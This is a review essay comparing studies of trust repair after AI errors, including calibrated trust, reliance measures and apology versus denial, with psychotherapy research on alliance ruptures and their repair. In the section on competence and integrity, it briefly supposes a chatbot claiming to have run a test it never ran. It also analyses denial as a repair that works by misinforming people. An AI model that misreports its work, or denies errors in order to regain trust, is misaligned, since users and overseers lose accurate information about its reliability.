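# Repairing user trust after AI errors, compared with rupture repair in psychotherapy

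## What it means to restore trust and to restore calibrated trust

Trust repair is what a party at fault does to win back the trust of someone it has let down. The idea comes from research on people, much of it on colleagues and employers. Since about 2015, researchers have also tested it on robots, automated vehicles and AI advisers. An AI system, or the company behind it, can apologise for an error, explain it, deny it, promise to do better, compensate the user or change how the system works. Psychotherapists have studied a related problem for decades. They call a strain or breakdown in the working relationship between therapist and patient a rupture, and they study how to respond to it and whether repairing it helps the patient.

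Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the filing deadline of a tax form, then sees on the tax office's website that the date is wrong and tells the chatbot. The chatbot thanks her, apologises for the confusion and offers a new date. She now has to decide how far to believe that date and the ten answers after it. The apology may well have changed how she feels about the chatbot. Most of the difficulty in judging trust repair lies in a separate question, which is whether the apology gives her any information about how often the chatbot will be right.

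### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on how people use automated systems, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Both conditions are necessary, because people don't need to trust a source if they can check every answer without effort or if they would lose nothing by believing a wrong one.

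Trust in this sense is a state of mind, while reliance is what the person does with the system's output, such as accepting or rejecting an answer. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about the system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Any of these steps can fail. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. People can also rely on advice from a source they distrust. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, describe a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still concludes that the advice is the best option she has. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated willingness to rely on an AI system correlated with how often they followed its advice at r = .425, which leaves more than four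 fifths of the variation in their behaviour unexplained. A rise in questionnaire scores after an apology is therefore weak evidence that people will use the system differently.

Calibrated trust matches what a system can actually do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capability overtrust. Their examples include the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew relied on a faulty navigation system and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Undertrust, which they call distrust, is trust that falls short of the system's capability. They cite paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

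If the goal is calibrated trust, a fall in trust after an error isn't necessarily damage. Suppose an assistant gets 80 answers in 100 right. One user thought it was nearly infallible, catches a mistake, and now expects about 80. Her expectation is now accurate, and an apology that raised it back to 100 would make it wrong again. Another user expected 80 all along but expects 40 after the same mistake, perhaps because people can judge an AI's errors more harshly than a human's. Raising his trust would make it more accurate. The same apology could raise both users' trust, and nobody can tell which of them it helped without knowing how reliable the assistant is.

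The usual definitions of repair treat success as an increase in trust and leave out calibration. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004), an influential study of trust between people, defines repair efforts as activities meant to make someone's trusting beliefs and intentions more positive after a violation. *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (Pak and Rovira, 2023) applies the same idea to machines, defining repair as an act by an autonomous system to increase a person's trust after a violation.

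### Two users who accept the same number of answers

Trust that matches a system's average reliability is only partly calibrated. Lee and See also describe resolution, which is how precisely a person's trust distinguishes more capable systems from less capable ones, and temporal specificity, which is how closely trust follows moment-to-moment changes in a system's capability. For a chatbot user, this means telling right answers from wrong ones.

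Suppose an assistant gets 80 of 100 answers right, and two users each accept 80 of the 100. One picks at random, while the other has some sense of when the assistant goes wrong. The second user will probably accept fewer wrong answers, even though both accept the same number overall.

| | Accepts at random | Accepts with discernment |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 64 | 76 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 16 | 4 |
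| Right answers rejected | 16 | 4 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 4 | 16 |
| Handled correctly | 68 | 92 |

"Handled correctly" means that the user accepted a right answer or rejected a wrong one. Both users accept 80% of answers, which matches the assistant's accuracy, so on average both look perfectly calibrated. But the user who accepts answers at random handles 24 fewer correctly than the other user. If she had accepted every answer, she would have done better, handling 80 correctly.

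*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formula. If a share *p* of the recommendations is right, and a person accepts a share *a* of them without being able to tell right from wrong, she can expect to handle a share *a·p* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*) correctly. Here that is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The paper also proposes a score for the quality of reliance, from 0 for the worst possible result at a given rate of acceptance to 1 for the best. At 80 acceptances, results can range from 60 to 100, so the random user scores (68 − 60)/40 = 0.2 and the discerning one 0.8. The framework assumes a choice between two options, where rejecting a wrong recommendation yields the right one. When a user asks a chatbot an open question, rejecting a wrong answer only keeps her from acting on it.

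Under this formula, a repair can raise people's scores without helping them tell right advice from wrong. As long as the system is right more often than not, they score higher simply by accepting more of its advice. If the random user goes from 80 acceptances to 90, her expected score rises from 68 to 74. Something like this seems to have happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), which tested AI advice with and without plain-language explanations. Explanations raised the measured appropriateness of reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on following advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. The paper warns against reading the gain as better discrimination.

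### Measures of appropriate reliance

Schemmer and colleagues raise a further objection to counting acceptances. If a user accepts a right answer that she would have given anyway, the assistant has only confirmed her, and the acceptance reveals nothing about her judgment. So they have people answer first, then show them the advice, then let them revise. They set aside the cases where person and AI agreed from the start and compute two ratios from the rest:

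- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): of the cases where the person began wrong and the advice was right, the share in which she switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR): of the cases where the person began right and the advice was wrong, the share in which she kept her own answer.

Neither ratio can be calculated from the table above, because it doesn't include first answers. Suppose the discerning user had written hers down, and she was wrong on 40 of the 80 questions the assistant got right. If she switched to the assistant's answer on 36 of those 40, her RAIR is 90%. Suppose she was also right on 10 of the 20 questions the assistant got wrong, and kept her answer on 8 of them. Her RSR is then 80%. Both ratios are needed to describe her, because a user who always follows the advice has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, while a user who never follows it has a RAIR of 0% and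 an RSR of 100%.

Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 200 people, who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Each person judged 16 reviews with help from a classifier, and the researchers chose the reviews so that half of the classifier's advice was wrong. Some participants also saw which words had influenced its classification. Their RAIR was 38.9%, against 29.6% for the others, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). RSR hardly differed (69.5% against 71.9%), and stated trust was also similar (4.40 against 4.45 on a seven-point scale). So the people who saw the words were somewhat better at taking good advice and not measurably worse at resisting bad advice, a difference that a trust questionnaire alone would not have shown.

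Researchers still don't agree on which measure to use. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that assessed appropriate reliance through people's decisions. Ten used RAIR, 13 counted acceptances of wrong advice, and 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions. They conclude that trust ratings do not show whether reliance is appropriate. They also note that researchers know little about how reliance develops over time, which makes repair harder to study. Where the advice is a number, some experimenters use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from her first estimate towards the adviser's, as a share of the distance between the two. Someone who guesses 100, hears 200 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The weight alone does not show whether she was right to rely on the advice that much.

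Language models make this harder. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) observe in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that an answer can be partly right, or concern a personal decision with no agreed correct answer. They add that models state invented facts in the same fluent and often confident language as true ones, which gives users few signs to tell them apart. Models also apologize in this language.

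### How each repair strategy could work

Esterwood and Robert surveyed 22 studies of human–robot interaction in *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI* (2022) and found four main strategies for repairing trust. An apology expresses remorse and admits fault, openly or by implication. A denial shifts the blame elsewhere. An explanation gives the reason for the failure; their example is a robot that missed an object because its sensors were out of calibration. A promise commits to doing better next time. One study also tested compensation, which gives the user something to make up for the loss.

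In *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction*, Esterwood (2023) hypothesizes that apologies work by getting the person to forgive, denials by misinforming her, explanations by informing her, and promises by helping her forget, since they draw attention away from the past and towards the future. Compensation and changed behaviour fall outside this scheme. Compensation makes up for a loss without changing the odds of another error. Changed behaviour gives the user a new record to observe, and a system's record is one of the bases on which, according to Lee and See, people form their trust.

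If these mechanisms are right, the strategies differ considerably in how much they can help calibrate trust. A true explanation can help the user predict where the assistant will err next. For example, a user who learns that an assistant's tax data ends with last year's rules knows which answers to check. Forgiving and forgetting don't help her predict errors, though they may help someone who has overreacted. Denial, on this account, restores trust only to the extent that the user comes to believe something false.

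Pak and Rovira treat trust repair as an attempt to change an attitude, which can succeed by two routes. On the central route, the message carries real information about the error, and the user has the motivation and mental capacity to work through it. On the peripheral route, the message is mostly an emotional appeal, which the user takes at face value. Drawing on general research on persuasion, they predict that trust won by the central route will last and that repetition will strengthen it, while trust won by the peripheral route will fade and repeated apologies will become less effective. The route depends on the listener as much as on the message, so a tired or hurried user may treat a careful explanation as a mere courtesy. A detailed but false explanation could presumably also persuade by the central route, and the misplaced trust it created would then last.

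### Competence, integrity and the value of a denial

Whether an apology works also depends on whether people attribute the failure to a lack of ability (a competence violation) or to a lack of honesty or principle (an integrity violation). Kim and colleagues showed how much this attribution can change the effect of the same words.

In their first experiment, 200 students played a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. They watched a filmed interview in which the recruiter said the candidate had been accused at her last job of filing a return that understated a client's capital gains. In one version, the accusation was that she had not known the tax rules well enough, and in the other, that she had done it on purpose. The candidate then either took responsibility, apologised and said it would not happen again, or she denied the charge and blamed office politics.

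The apology worked better than the denial after the competence accusation. Students rated the candidate's integrity at 5.32 out of 7 if she apologised and 4.27 if she denied the accusation. The denial worked better after the integrity accusation, with a rating of 4.39 compared with 2.73 for the apology. Willingness to hire her followed the same pattern, but ratings of her competence did not. Kim and colleagues explain the reversal by the way people weigh evidence. A capable person can sometimes perform badly, so one mistake is weak evidence about ability, and an apology's promise of improvement raises trust more than its admission of fault lowers it. However, people assume that only a dishonest person acts dishonestly, so they take a confession as proof of dishonesty and give the promise little weight.

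Neither the apology nor the denial fully repaired trust. In a pilot study with 71 other students, the accusation of deliberate misfiling cut willingness to hire from 4.84 to 2.00. In the main experiment, willingness to hire was 3.57 after an apology and 4.45 after a denial. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different students.

After an integrity violation, denial was the better repair in the sense that it raised trust more than confession did. But a manager who hears the candidate admit that she falsified a return has good reason to trust her less. If the confession was true, the low rating that followed was more accurate than the higher one a false denial would have earned.

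The second experiment allows a check on this, because its 444 student participants also read a memo giving the state accountancy board's ruling. When the board found the candidate guilty of deliberate misfiling, students rated her integrity at 2.63 if she had apologised and 2.72 if she had denied the charge. The candidate who denied it was rated no lower, although she had also lied to the recruiter. Students were less willing to hire her, however, with a rating of 2.82 against 4.07 for the candidate who had apologised. Still, Kim and colleagues found almost no penalty for the false denial on most of their measures, and they feared that the incentive to lie would remain. When the board cleared the candidate of the same charge, students rated her integrity at 3.39 if she had apologised for something she never did and 5.30 if she had denied it.

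Later experiments on organisations have produced mixed results. *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt* (Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis, 2017) found that denial repaired trust better than apology for a company accused of corruption. *Communication after an integrity based trust violation*, an experiment with 368 people, found that apology both helped and harmed trust. It helped because people found it more credible than a refusal or an excuse, but it also did harm by another path.

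How far this carries over to AI is uncertain. The students saw the candidate once, on film, while people use the same assistant every day and can observe its later behaviour. Users also have to judge for themselves what kind of failure an AI has made. If a chatbot misreads a table, most users will probably call it incompetence; if it reports having run a test that it never ran, they may well call it dishonesty, whatever happened inside the model. The wrongly filed return was identical in both of Kim and colleagues' versions and only the account of it differed, so a company that describes a failure as a bug is already influencing whether its users see incompetence or dishonesty.

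### What to ask of a repair

To judge a claim that a repair worked, one has to know what the researchers measured. Of the 22 robot studies in Esterwood and Robert's survey, 19 measured trust or closely related behaviour, such as compliance, and two measured performance. Pak and Rovira add that most studies take only one measurement, after the repair. That is enough to compare an apology with an explanation, but not to show how far trust had fallen or whether it fully recovered.

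It also matters whether the system's reliability changed between the error and the next answer. An experimenter can hold reliability fixed and vary only what users are told. A company that apologises and ships a corrected model in the same week changes both, and its users may not know which change they are responding to.

Trust repair also has to be judged by whether trust changed in line with the system's reliability. If the system is no better than before, a recovery in trust is good only if trust had dropped too far. If the system has improved and people still avoid it, the repair has failed, even if they found the apology sincere. In either case, an average can hide the difference between the two users who each accepted 80 answers, so the evidence has to include how often people caught wrong answers.

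## How psychotherapists recognise and repair a rupture

Psychotherapists look for signs of strain in the working relationship between therapist and patient, which they call the alliance. They do this because a problem between two people is usually harder to establish than a filing date, which a user can look up. A therapist may set an exercise that the patient thinks is pointless, or ask a question that she hears as criticism, and they can't look up who is right.

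### The alliance and its strains

The psychologist Edward Bordin gave the most influential account of the alliance in 1979. In his view, its strength depends on how far therapist and patient agree on the goals of treatment and the tasks that serve those goals, and on their bond, meaning how much they trust and respect each other. Zilcha-Mano and Muran (2024), in *Thinking Transtheoretically About Alliance and Rupture*, point out that earlier accounts put more weight on the patient's adherence to the therapist's agenda, while Bordin put more on mutual agreement.

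A rupture can start in any part of the alliance. *Repairing Alliance Ruptures* (Safran, Muran and Eubanks-Carter, 2011) gives an example for each part. In the first, a patient with panic attacks wants immediate relief, while the therapist thinks the goal should be insight. In the second, a patient wants to make sense of his past, but his therapist prefers practical work on the present. In the third, a patient feels that her therapist is patronising her. These strains often occur together, since a patient whose therapist won't discuss the goals may well also feel disrespected.

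Jeremy Safran and Christopher Muran, who did much of the research on ruptures, extended Bordin's account. In their view, a therapist and client who argue about homework are also negotiating two needs: agency, the need to assert oneself and have an effect, and communion, the need to feel close to another person and recognised by them. Safran and Muran describe a rupture as a breakdown in this negotiation, to which both people contribute.

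This makes the alliance broader than trust. Lee and See define trust in relation to a goal the person already has, while Bordin counts agreement on goals as part of the alliance. A patient can think her therapist is honest and skilled and still have a weak alliance with him because he is working towards something she doesn't want. The quality of the alliance is one of the most consistent predictors of treatment outcome. Muran and Eubanks (2020), in *The Science of the Therapist Under Pressure*, cite a meta-analysis of almost 300 studies, with more than 30,000 patients, that found a moderate association between alliance and outcome.

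### Withdrawal and confrontation

Safran and Muran classify ruptures by how people behave in them. In a withdrawal rupture, a person moves away from the other person or the work, or hides her feelings to keep the peace. In a confrontation rupture, she moves against the other person or the work.

Suppose a therapist has asked a patient who sleeps badly to keep a thought record, a form for writing down each worrying thought and the evidence for and against it. At the next session he asks how it went. "Fine," she says. "Really useful, actually." He suggests another week of it. "Sure, whatever you think is best," she answers, and starts a long story about her sister's wedding. She thought the form was pointless and left most of it blank, but she has withdrawn instead of telling him.

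Another patient with the same homework puts three completed forms on the table. "I've done these every week and I still can't sleep," she says. "Have you read a single one?" The therapist replies that the method takes time. "You said that in March," she says. "I don't think you know what you're doing." She is confronting him, so he will almost certainly notice the rupture.

In Safran and Muran's terms, the first patient gives up her own wishes to protect the relationship, while the second asserts hers even though this damages it. The second patient gives the therapist far more to work with, because he knows what she objects to and can find out whether she is right. The first patient's politeness looks like cooperation, so he may continue for months with a treatment that she has stopped taking part in.

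Safran and colleagues describe Liz, a 26-year-old patient with a history of depression and of relationships with domineering men. She seemed receptive to treatment, but her therapist noticed that he kept asking concrete questions to keep the sessions running smoothly, and he began to doubt that she was emotionally engaged in what she was telling him. When he raised this, she asked him what he thought, explaining that he was in charge because he was the doctor. It emerged that she needed to know exactly what he wanted so that she would not disappoint him. A count of how often Liz went along with her therapist would have suggested a strong relationship, and the first sign of trouble was his own unease.

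Safran and colleagues summarise a study of 151 sessions with five patients. The patients reported ruptures in 42% of sessions, while judges who read the transcripts found markers of rupture in 77%. The two sets of reports were not significantly associated, so patients and judges often disagreed about which sessions contained ruptures. Patients may have overlooked ruptures or kept quiet about them, but judges may also have counted behaviour that troubled nobody.

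Therapists notice a good deal of tension. In two other studies in the same review, they reported ruptures more often than their patients did (56% against 37% in one, 43% against 19% in the other). But they may still miss what matters most. Muran and Eubanks describe a study of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) for anxiety in which observers and therapists rated how much patients resisted the work, for instance by ignoring or disagreeing with the therapist. The observers' ratings better predicted whether patients did their homework and how well treatment went.

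Therapists who notice a rupture may still respond badly. In the 1970s, Hans Strupp and his colleagues at Vanderbilt University compared patients who had done well with patients who had done badly under the same therapists. The therapists tended to respond to hostility by becoming cold and distant, and Strupp found no case in which a therapist had successfully confronted or resolved a difficult patient's hostility. Other studies that Muran and Eubanks review found that some therapists respond to tension by sticking more closely to their method. Cognitive therapists, for example, challenge patients' thinking harder even when patients complain that their therapist doesn't listen. This rigidity is associated with poor results and dropout, although a difficult case could cause both the rigidity and the dropout.

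### The Rupture Resolution Rating System

Catherine Eubanks, Muran and Safran developed the Rupture Resolution Rating System (3RS) so that observers, including graduate students, could code ruptures from recordings without a transcript. Observers typically work through a session in five-minute segments and note what the patient and therapist do. According to the protocol of a German clinical trial, *Mentalization-based treatment versus bona fide treatment for patients with borderline personality disorder* (2025), the system has seven markers of withdrawal, seven of confrontation and ten repair strategies. Researchers have since applied the 3RS to language models.

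The withdrawal markers are denying a problem, giving minimal answers, talking in abstractions, telling stories or changing the subject to avoid the work, deferring to the therapist, showing feelings that don't match one's words, and becoming self-critical or hopeless. Four of the confrontation markers are complaints about the therapist, the activities of therapy, its practical arrangements, and its progress. The others are rejecting what the therapist proposes, defending oneself against the therapist, and trying to control or pressure them.

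The therapist carries out all ten repair strategies. The examples below are invented, and most would suit one or the other of the two patients with the thought record.

| Strategy | What the therapist might say |
|---|---|
| Clarify a misunderstanding | "I wasn't testing you with the form. I wanted us to see which worries keep coming back." |
| Change the task or goal | "Let's drop the form and talk through your week instead." |
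| Explain the task or the reason for it | "A written thought is easier to check against the facts." |
| Invite her thoughts and feelings about him or the therapy | "What was it like when I handed you the form again?" |
| Acknowledge his own contribution | "I set you homework and then didn't look at it." |
| Disclose his own experience of the exchange | "I notice that I've been hurrying us along today." |
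| Link the rupture to a pattern between the two of them | "I think I also pressed on last month, when you doubted the sleep diary." |
| Link it to patterns in her other relationships | "Does something like this happen with your manager?" |
| Validate her defensive stance | "If the form seemed pointless, it makes sense that you stopped." |
| Redirect her to the work | "Can we go back to what happened on Tuesday night?" |

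Observers rate from 1 to 5 how much each marker and strategy affected the alliance, how well the therapist and client resolved the ruptures, and how much the therapist caused or worsened them. Observers have agreed closely, with coefficients between .85 and .98, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Cirasola, Szegedi and colleagues (2024), in *You can't really have a relationship with them because they just ask you questions*, used the revised 2022 version of the system, which groups the withdrawal markers under three headings: masking one's experience, avoiding and shutting down. This version also includes the patient's contributions to the repair, such as saying what the rupture was like for her or acknowledging her own share in it. The lowest rating on its repair scale means that the attempt left the alliance worse than before.

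The significance ratings are essential because markers are too common for their presence alone to distinguish a treatment in trouble from an ordinary one. Muran, Eubanks and Wallner Samstag (2022), in *Rupture in a Wicked and Wonderful World*, report that studies with observer-based tools found withdrawal markers in every session and confrontation markers in 43% to 91% of sessions.

An easier method uses only the patient's questionnaires. In one study of 44 patients, described by Safran and colleagues, a drop of at least one point in the alliance score counted as a rupture. The researchers considered it resolved if the score returned to within a quarter of a point of its earlier level in three to five sessions. Half of the cases included such an episode. Like the usual standard in research on trust repair, this one can't distinguish a patient whose therapist changed a poor plan from one who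 was persuaded to put up with it. It also misses a patient like the one with the blank form, who may never have lowered her score. *The Difficult Task of Assessing and Interpreting Treatment Deterioration* notes that the 3RS picks up more ruptures than a search for falling scores does.

### Getting the work going again

Muran and colleagues distinguish two broad ways of repairing a rupture. In immediate repair, the therapist deals with the problem quickly so that treatment can continue. In exploratory repair, which Muran and colleagues call expressive, the therapist and patient discuss the rupture itself.

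The simplest immediate repair may take a single exchange, in which the therapist explains what he meant, corrects a misunderstanding or tells the patient that her reaction makes sense. If that isn't enough, the therapist and patient can renegotiate the task or goal. With the help of 12 experts in CBT, Muran and his colleagues mapped how this might go. A therapist who senses reluctance can change the exercise without discussing it. He can also ask what got in the way, learn that the patient sees no point in the thought record, and work out another way with her to track her worries. Or he can listen to her objections, explain the purpose of the record better and get her agreement to continue with it.

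These routes differ in how much the therapist learns. If he quietly changes the exercise, the patient gets a better task, but he has only guessed at her objection, which he would have learned by asking. If he explains the exercise and she agrees to continue, only her view of the treatment has changed. That is a good result if the thought record suits her problem and she had misunderstood it. If it doesn't suit her problem, he has talked her out of a sound objection, and her alliance score could rise just as much.

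*Renegotiating tasks or goals as rupture repair* (2022) compared the experts' map of repair steps with recordings of six CBT cases, two sessions from each. The recordings gave some support to many of the steps, but less to their order. Therapists combined strategies in various ways. *Testing the alliance rupture repair model on two cases* compared two cases of short-term psychodynamic therapy and found that the therapist used acceptance, validation, curiosity and engagement more often in the case where repair succeeded. With only one success and one failure, it's impossible to tell whether these responses produced the repair or whether the therapist used them more because the patient was easier to work with.

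### Examining what happened

Safran and Muran's best-known model describes exploratory repair. They developed it by drafting a sequence of steps and revising it against sessions in which patients and therapists had worked through a rupture. Safran and Kraus (2014), in *Alliance Ruptures, Impasses, and Enactments*, give it in four stages:

1. The therapist notices the behaviour that marks the rupture, such as a sudden change of subject or his own boredom.
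2. He invites the patient to look at it with him.
3. If she avoids the subject, perhaps because she fears his reaction, he helps her talk about what makes it hard.
4. Together they explore the wish or need behind the rupture.

How the patient moves through these stages depends on the kind of rupture. A withdrawn patient usually starts with a hedged complaint and moves towards a plain one, such as "I don't find this task helpful". An angry patient moves from blame to the hurt or disappointment behind it, and may end by saying what she needs from the therapist. Many ruptures mix the two, in which case the therapist first helps the patient state the complaint clearly.

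The main technique is metacommunication, which means talking about the conversation while it is going on. The therapist tentatively offers his own impression of only what has just happened. For example, Safran and Kraus would have him tell a patient that what she is saying right now seems abstract to him, which she can dispute. Telling her "You tend to speak in a very abstract way" would be a judgment on her character.

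One example is Ruth, a divorced woman of 52 who had agreed to 30 sessions. She told long stories in a flat voice and seldom paused for a response. Her therapist felt distant and sometimes just waited for the hour to end. When he first raised his disengagement with her, she readily explained that she controlled how she spoke because she feared abandonment. He wasn't reassured, because he suspected this openness might itself be a form of compliance.

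In the sixteenth session, the therapist interrupted the patient's story about a stray dog to say that he had been waiting for an opening and wondered whether she wanted his input at all. She said she did, but had assumed he didn't want to be involved. In later sessions she told him outright that she needed more from him emotionally and didn't want to have to be more interesting to keep his attention. The third stage came near the end of treatment, when she began to cry, stopped herself and said it was inappropriate to be upset about therapy ending. He told her it didn't seem inappropriate to him, and she then said that she wished he would care for her.

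Ruth assumed that her therapist was not really interested, and at the time she was largely right. He repaired the rupture by admitting that he had difficulty staying engaged, not by persuading her that she was wrong. Safran and Kraus report that this admission eventually made him more present, which gave her a new reason to trust him. However, clinicians who developed the treatment chose this case to illustrate their method, so it shows how such a repair can work but is little evidence of how often it does.

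Safran and Kraus tell therapists to expect that attempts at repair will cause new ruptures and that the same impasse will return. They also warn that some patients find questions about the relationship intrusive or irrelevant to their problems, and that a therapist who keeps asking can make them feel persecuted.

### What to do first, and with whom

Eubanks, Burckell and Goldfried (2018), in *Clinical Consensus Strategies to Repair Ruptures in the Therapeutic Alliance*, asked therapists of different schools how they would respond to ruptures. First, 69 therapists described ruptures. Then 177 therapists wrote responses to these situations, and the researchers identified the strategies in them. Finally, 134 peer-nominated experts rated how effective each strategy would be, with an average of about 22 experts per situation.

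The experts agreed that, in the session where the rupture happens, the therapist should validate the patient's experience and explore the rupture. They generally thought that pressing for change, for example by highlighting patterns in how the patient thinks, feels or behaves, was less effective in that session but effective in later ones. So the therapist who left the angry patient's three forms unread should first find out what it was like for her to do homework that he ignored. In a later session, he can ask whether she often feels ignored.

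Safran and Kraus also advise against drawing early parallels with the patient's other relationships, because patients can hear them as blame. *Rupture repair as a transtheoretical corrective experience* (2021) notes that linking a rupture to a wider pattern can help treatment but can also be a form of avoidance. A therapist who responds to a complaint about himself by discussing the patient's father has changed the subject, and if the complaint was fair, the effect is close to denying it.

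The consensus study measured expert opinion. The experts rated situations already identified as ruptures, so they did not have to notice withdrawal, which is the hard part of dealing with it. The evidence linking repair to better outcomes comes from other research, including a correlation of .24 across three studies in Safran and colleagues' review.

Some patients may not need this kind of work. Zilcha-Mano and Muran propose that therapists assess at intake how a person usually handles conflict and closeness, for example through an interview in which the patient tells five stories about difficult exchanges with people who matter to her. For patients with severe interpersonal struggles (Type A), repairing ruptures would be the main work of treatment. Patients who function well but struggle to assert themselves or to stay close to others (Type B) would receive another treatment, with a module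 on repair when trouble arises. Patients who form satisfying relationships (Type C) would need no special repair work, because simple steps such as clearing up a misunderstanding should resolve their few ruptures.

Zilcha-Mano and Muran say that nobody has tested this scheme directly. It is also hard to reconcile with the idea that both people create a rupture, because a therapist who has classed a patient as Type A can attribute any later complaint to her type, even a justified one. Zilcha-Mano and Muran do acknowledge that therapists have tendencies of their own, and suggest using these to match therapists with patients.

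Ruptures may be hardest to repair with patients who distrust their therapist from the start. Cirasola and colleagues followed Morgan, a severely depressed 17-year-old who mistrusted mental health professionals and stopped coming after seven of 28 planned sessions. Observers rated how prominently she masked her feelings at an average of 4.29 out of 5. Yet after six weeks she rated the alliance 61 out of 84, while her therapist rated it 50. His most prominent repair strategy was inviting her thoughts and feelings (3.71). Acknowledging his own contribution (2.29) and discussing or making a change of task or goal (1.86) were much less prominent. A different mix of strategies might not have kept her in treatment, because other things also worked against it, including her parents' limited involvement, and the researchers chose the case because it had failed.

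### The place of apology

Of the ten strategies in the 3RS, the closest to an apology is acknowledging one's own contribution to the rupture, though none is called an apology. *Responding to Key Process Markers as a Focus of Psychotherapy Training* lists among the core strategies inviting the patient to discuss the problem, exploring and validating her experience of it, and taking at least partial responsibility. The paper adds that responding well to a rupture may often require the therapist to depart from the treatment plan, at least for a while.

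A therapist who thinks he has sounded harsh says so and asks whether the patient heard it that way too. She may say yes, or that the tone was fine and the homework is the problem. Her answer gives him information he might have missed if he had apologised and closed the subject, and it may lead him to change the treatment. In most experiments on trust, the person who receives the apology can't reply. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, for example, students could rate the job candidate who apologised but could not answer her.

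Safran and Kraus add that acknowledging fault can confirm to the patient that she read the situation correctly, and so teach her to trust her own judgment. Learning this makes her better able to notice the therapist's next mistake, which merely forgiving him may not do.

Muran and colleagues hold that neither patient nor therapist should take full responsibility for a rupture. That principle fits a quarrel about the pace of treatment, but it fits badly when a therapist forgets an appointment or a chatbot gives the wrong filing date, because the patient or user did nothing to cause the error and exploring their part in it would be evasive.

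Muran also distinguishes repairing a rupture from keeping the patient in therapy. In Psychology Tools' *Profile* of him, he advises therapists to respond to a patient who wants to leave by making room to talk about how the therapist failed them, but "not with the intention to keep them". The patient may stay after such a conversation, and if they leave, the therapist may at least understand what went wrong.

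## Whether repairing ruptures improves the results of therapy

Psychotherapy researchers usually judge repair by outcomes such as whether the patient's symptoms ease or she drops out, because a patient can make peace with her therapist and remain just as depressed. Patients who go through a repair do better on average than patients who don't. It is much less clear that the repair causes this difference, and trials in which researchers trained therapists in repair have not shown a reliable benefit for patients.

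### How strong the associations are

Three meta-analyses, which pool the results of separate studies, examine how ruptures or their repair relate to the results of therapy. Safran and colleagues examined whether patients did better if their treatment included at least one episode in which the alliance fell and then recovered. In 2018, Eubanks, Muran and Safran compared patients whose ruptures were repaired with patients whose ruptures were not. Babl, Gómez Penedo and colleagues (2026), in *Alliance Ruptures and Psychotherapy Outcomes*, examined whether ruptures themselves are associated with worse results, without considering repair.

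| Meta-analysis | Association with outcome | Studies | Patients | Correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safran and colleagues, 2011 | Repair episodes | 3 | 148 | .24 (.09 to .39) |
| Eubanks, Muran and Safran, 2018 | Repaired ruptures | 11 | 1,314 | .29 (.10 to .47) |
| Babl and colleagues, 2026 | Ruptures | 4 | 301 | −.21 (−.29 to −.13) |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in outcomes that goes along with the other variable, which is about 8% for .29 and about 4% for −.21. If repair and outcome were unrelated, a randomly chosen patient with repaired ruptures would have a better result than a randomly chosen patient with unrepaired ruptures in 50 of every 100 such pairs. The 2018 analysis also reports its result as d = .62, meaning that the averages of the two groups lie .62 standard deviations apart. If outcomes follow a bell curve in both groups, the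 patient with repaired ruptures would do better in about 67 of every 100 pairs (95% interval: about 56 to 77). The association is large enough to matter to a clinic, but it is of little use for predicting how any one patient will fare.

The 2011 figure is based on very little data. The association was statistically significant in only one of the three studies, which had the fewest patients (25) and the highest correlation (.39).

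Babl and colleagues also had less independent evidence than 18 correlations would suggest, because 12 of them come from one study of 44 young people with borderline personality disorder. Observers in that study coded three sessions per patient, and the researchers related both the number and the intensity of ruptures to two outcomes. The statistical model allows for this overlap, but it can't make up for the lack of independent samples. The study's results also conflict, since ruptures in session 15 were associated with less improvement in borderline symptoms but more improvement in social functioning. Another 23 studies met all the other criteria for the meta-analysis but did not report the correlation it needed. If researchers are more likely to report a correlation when they find one, the true figure is closer to zero than −.21.

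The interpretation of the 2018 analysis also depends on its comparison group. Its abstract describes this group as patients with unrepaired ruptures, but a commentary, Drug and Alcohol Findings' *Resolving therapist-client tensions may promote recovery* (2018), describes it as patients with unresolved ruptures or none. The commentary raises the possibility that a repaired rupture does a patient more good than a relationship without ruptures. If the comparison was only with unrepaired ruptures, a simpler explanation is that ruptures may do harm and repair may just undo it.

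### Direct and indirect measures

Researchers can identify ruptures directly, by coding sessions with the 3RS or by asking after each session about tension or disagreement. They can also infer ruptures and repairs indirectly, from drops and rebounds in the patient's alliance scores.

A questionnaire misses whatever the patient doesn't notice or doesn't want to report. L., the patient in *The Difficult Task of Assessing and Interpreting Treatment Deterioration*, rated the alliance almost perfect after the third session and reported no ruptures during the whole treatment. His therapist reported one in each of the first three sessions and noted that he kept wandering off topic. An indirect measure would also have missed any ruptures after the third session, because L.'s scores hardly changed from then on.

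Observers see more, but they need at least an hour to code each hour of therapy, so studies that use them tend to be small or to sample a few sessions from each treatment.

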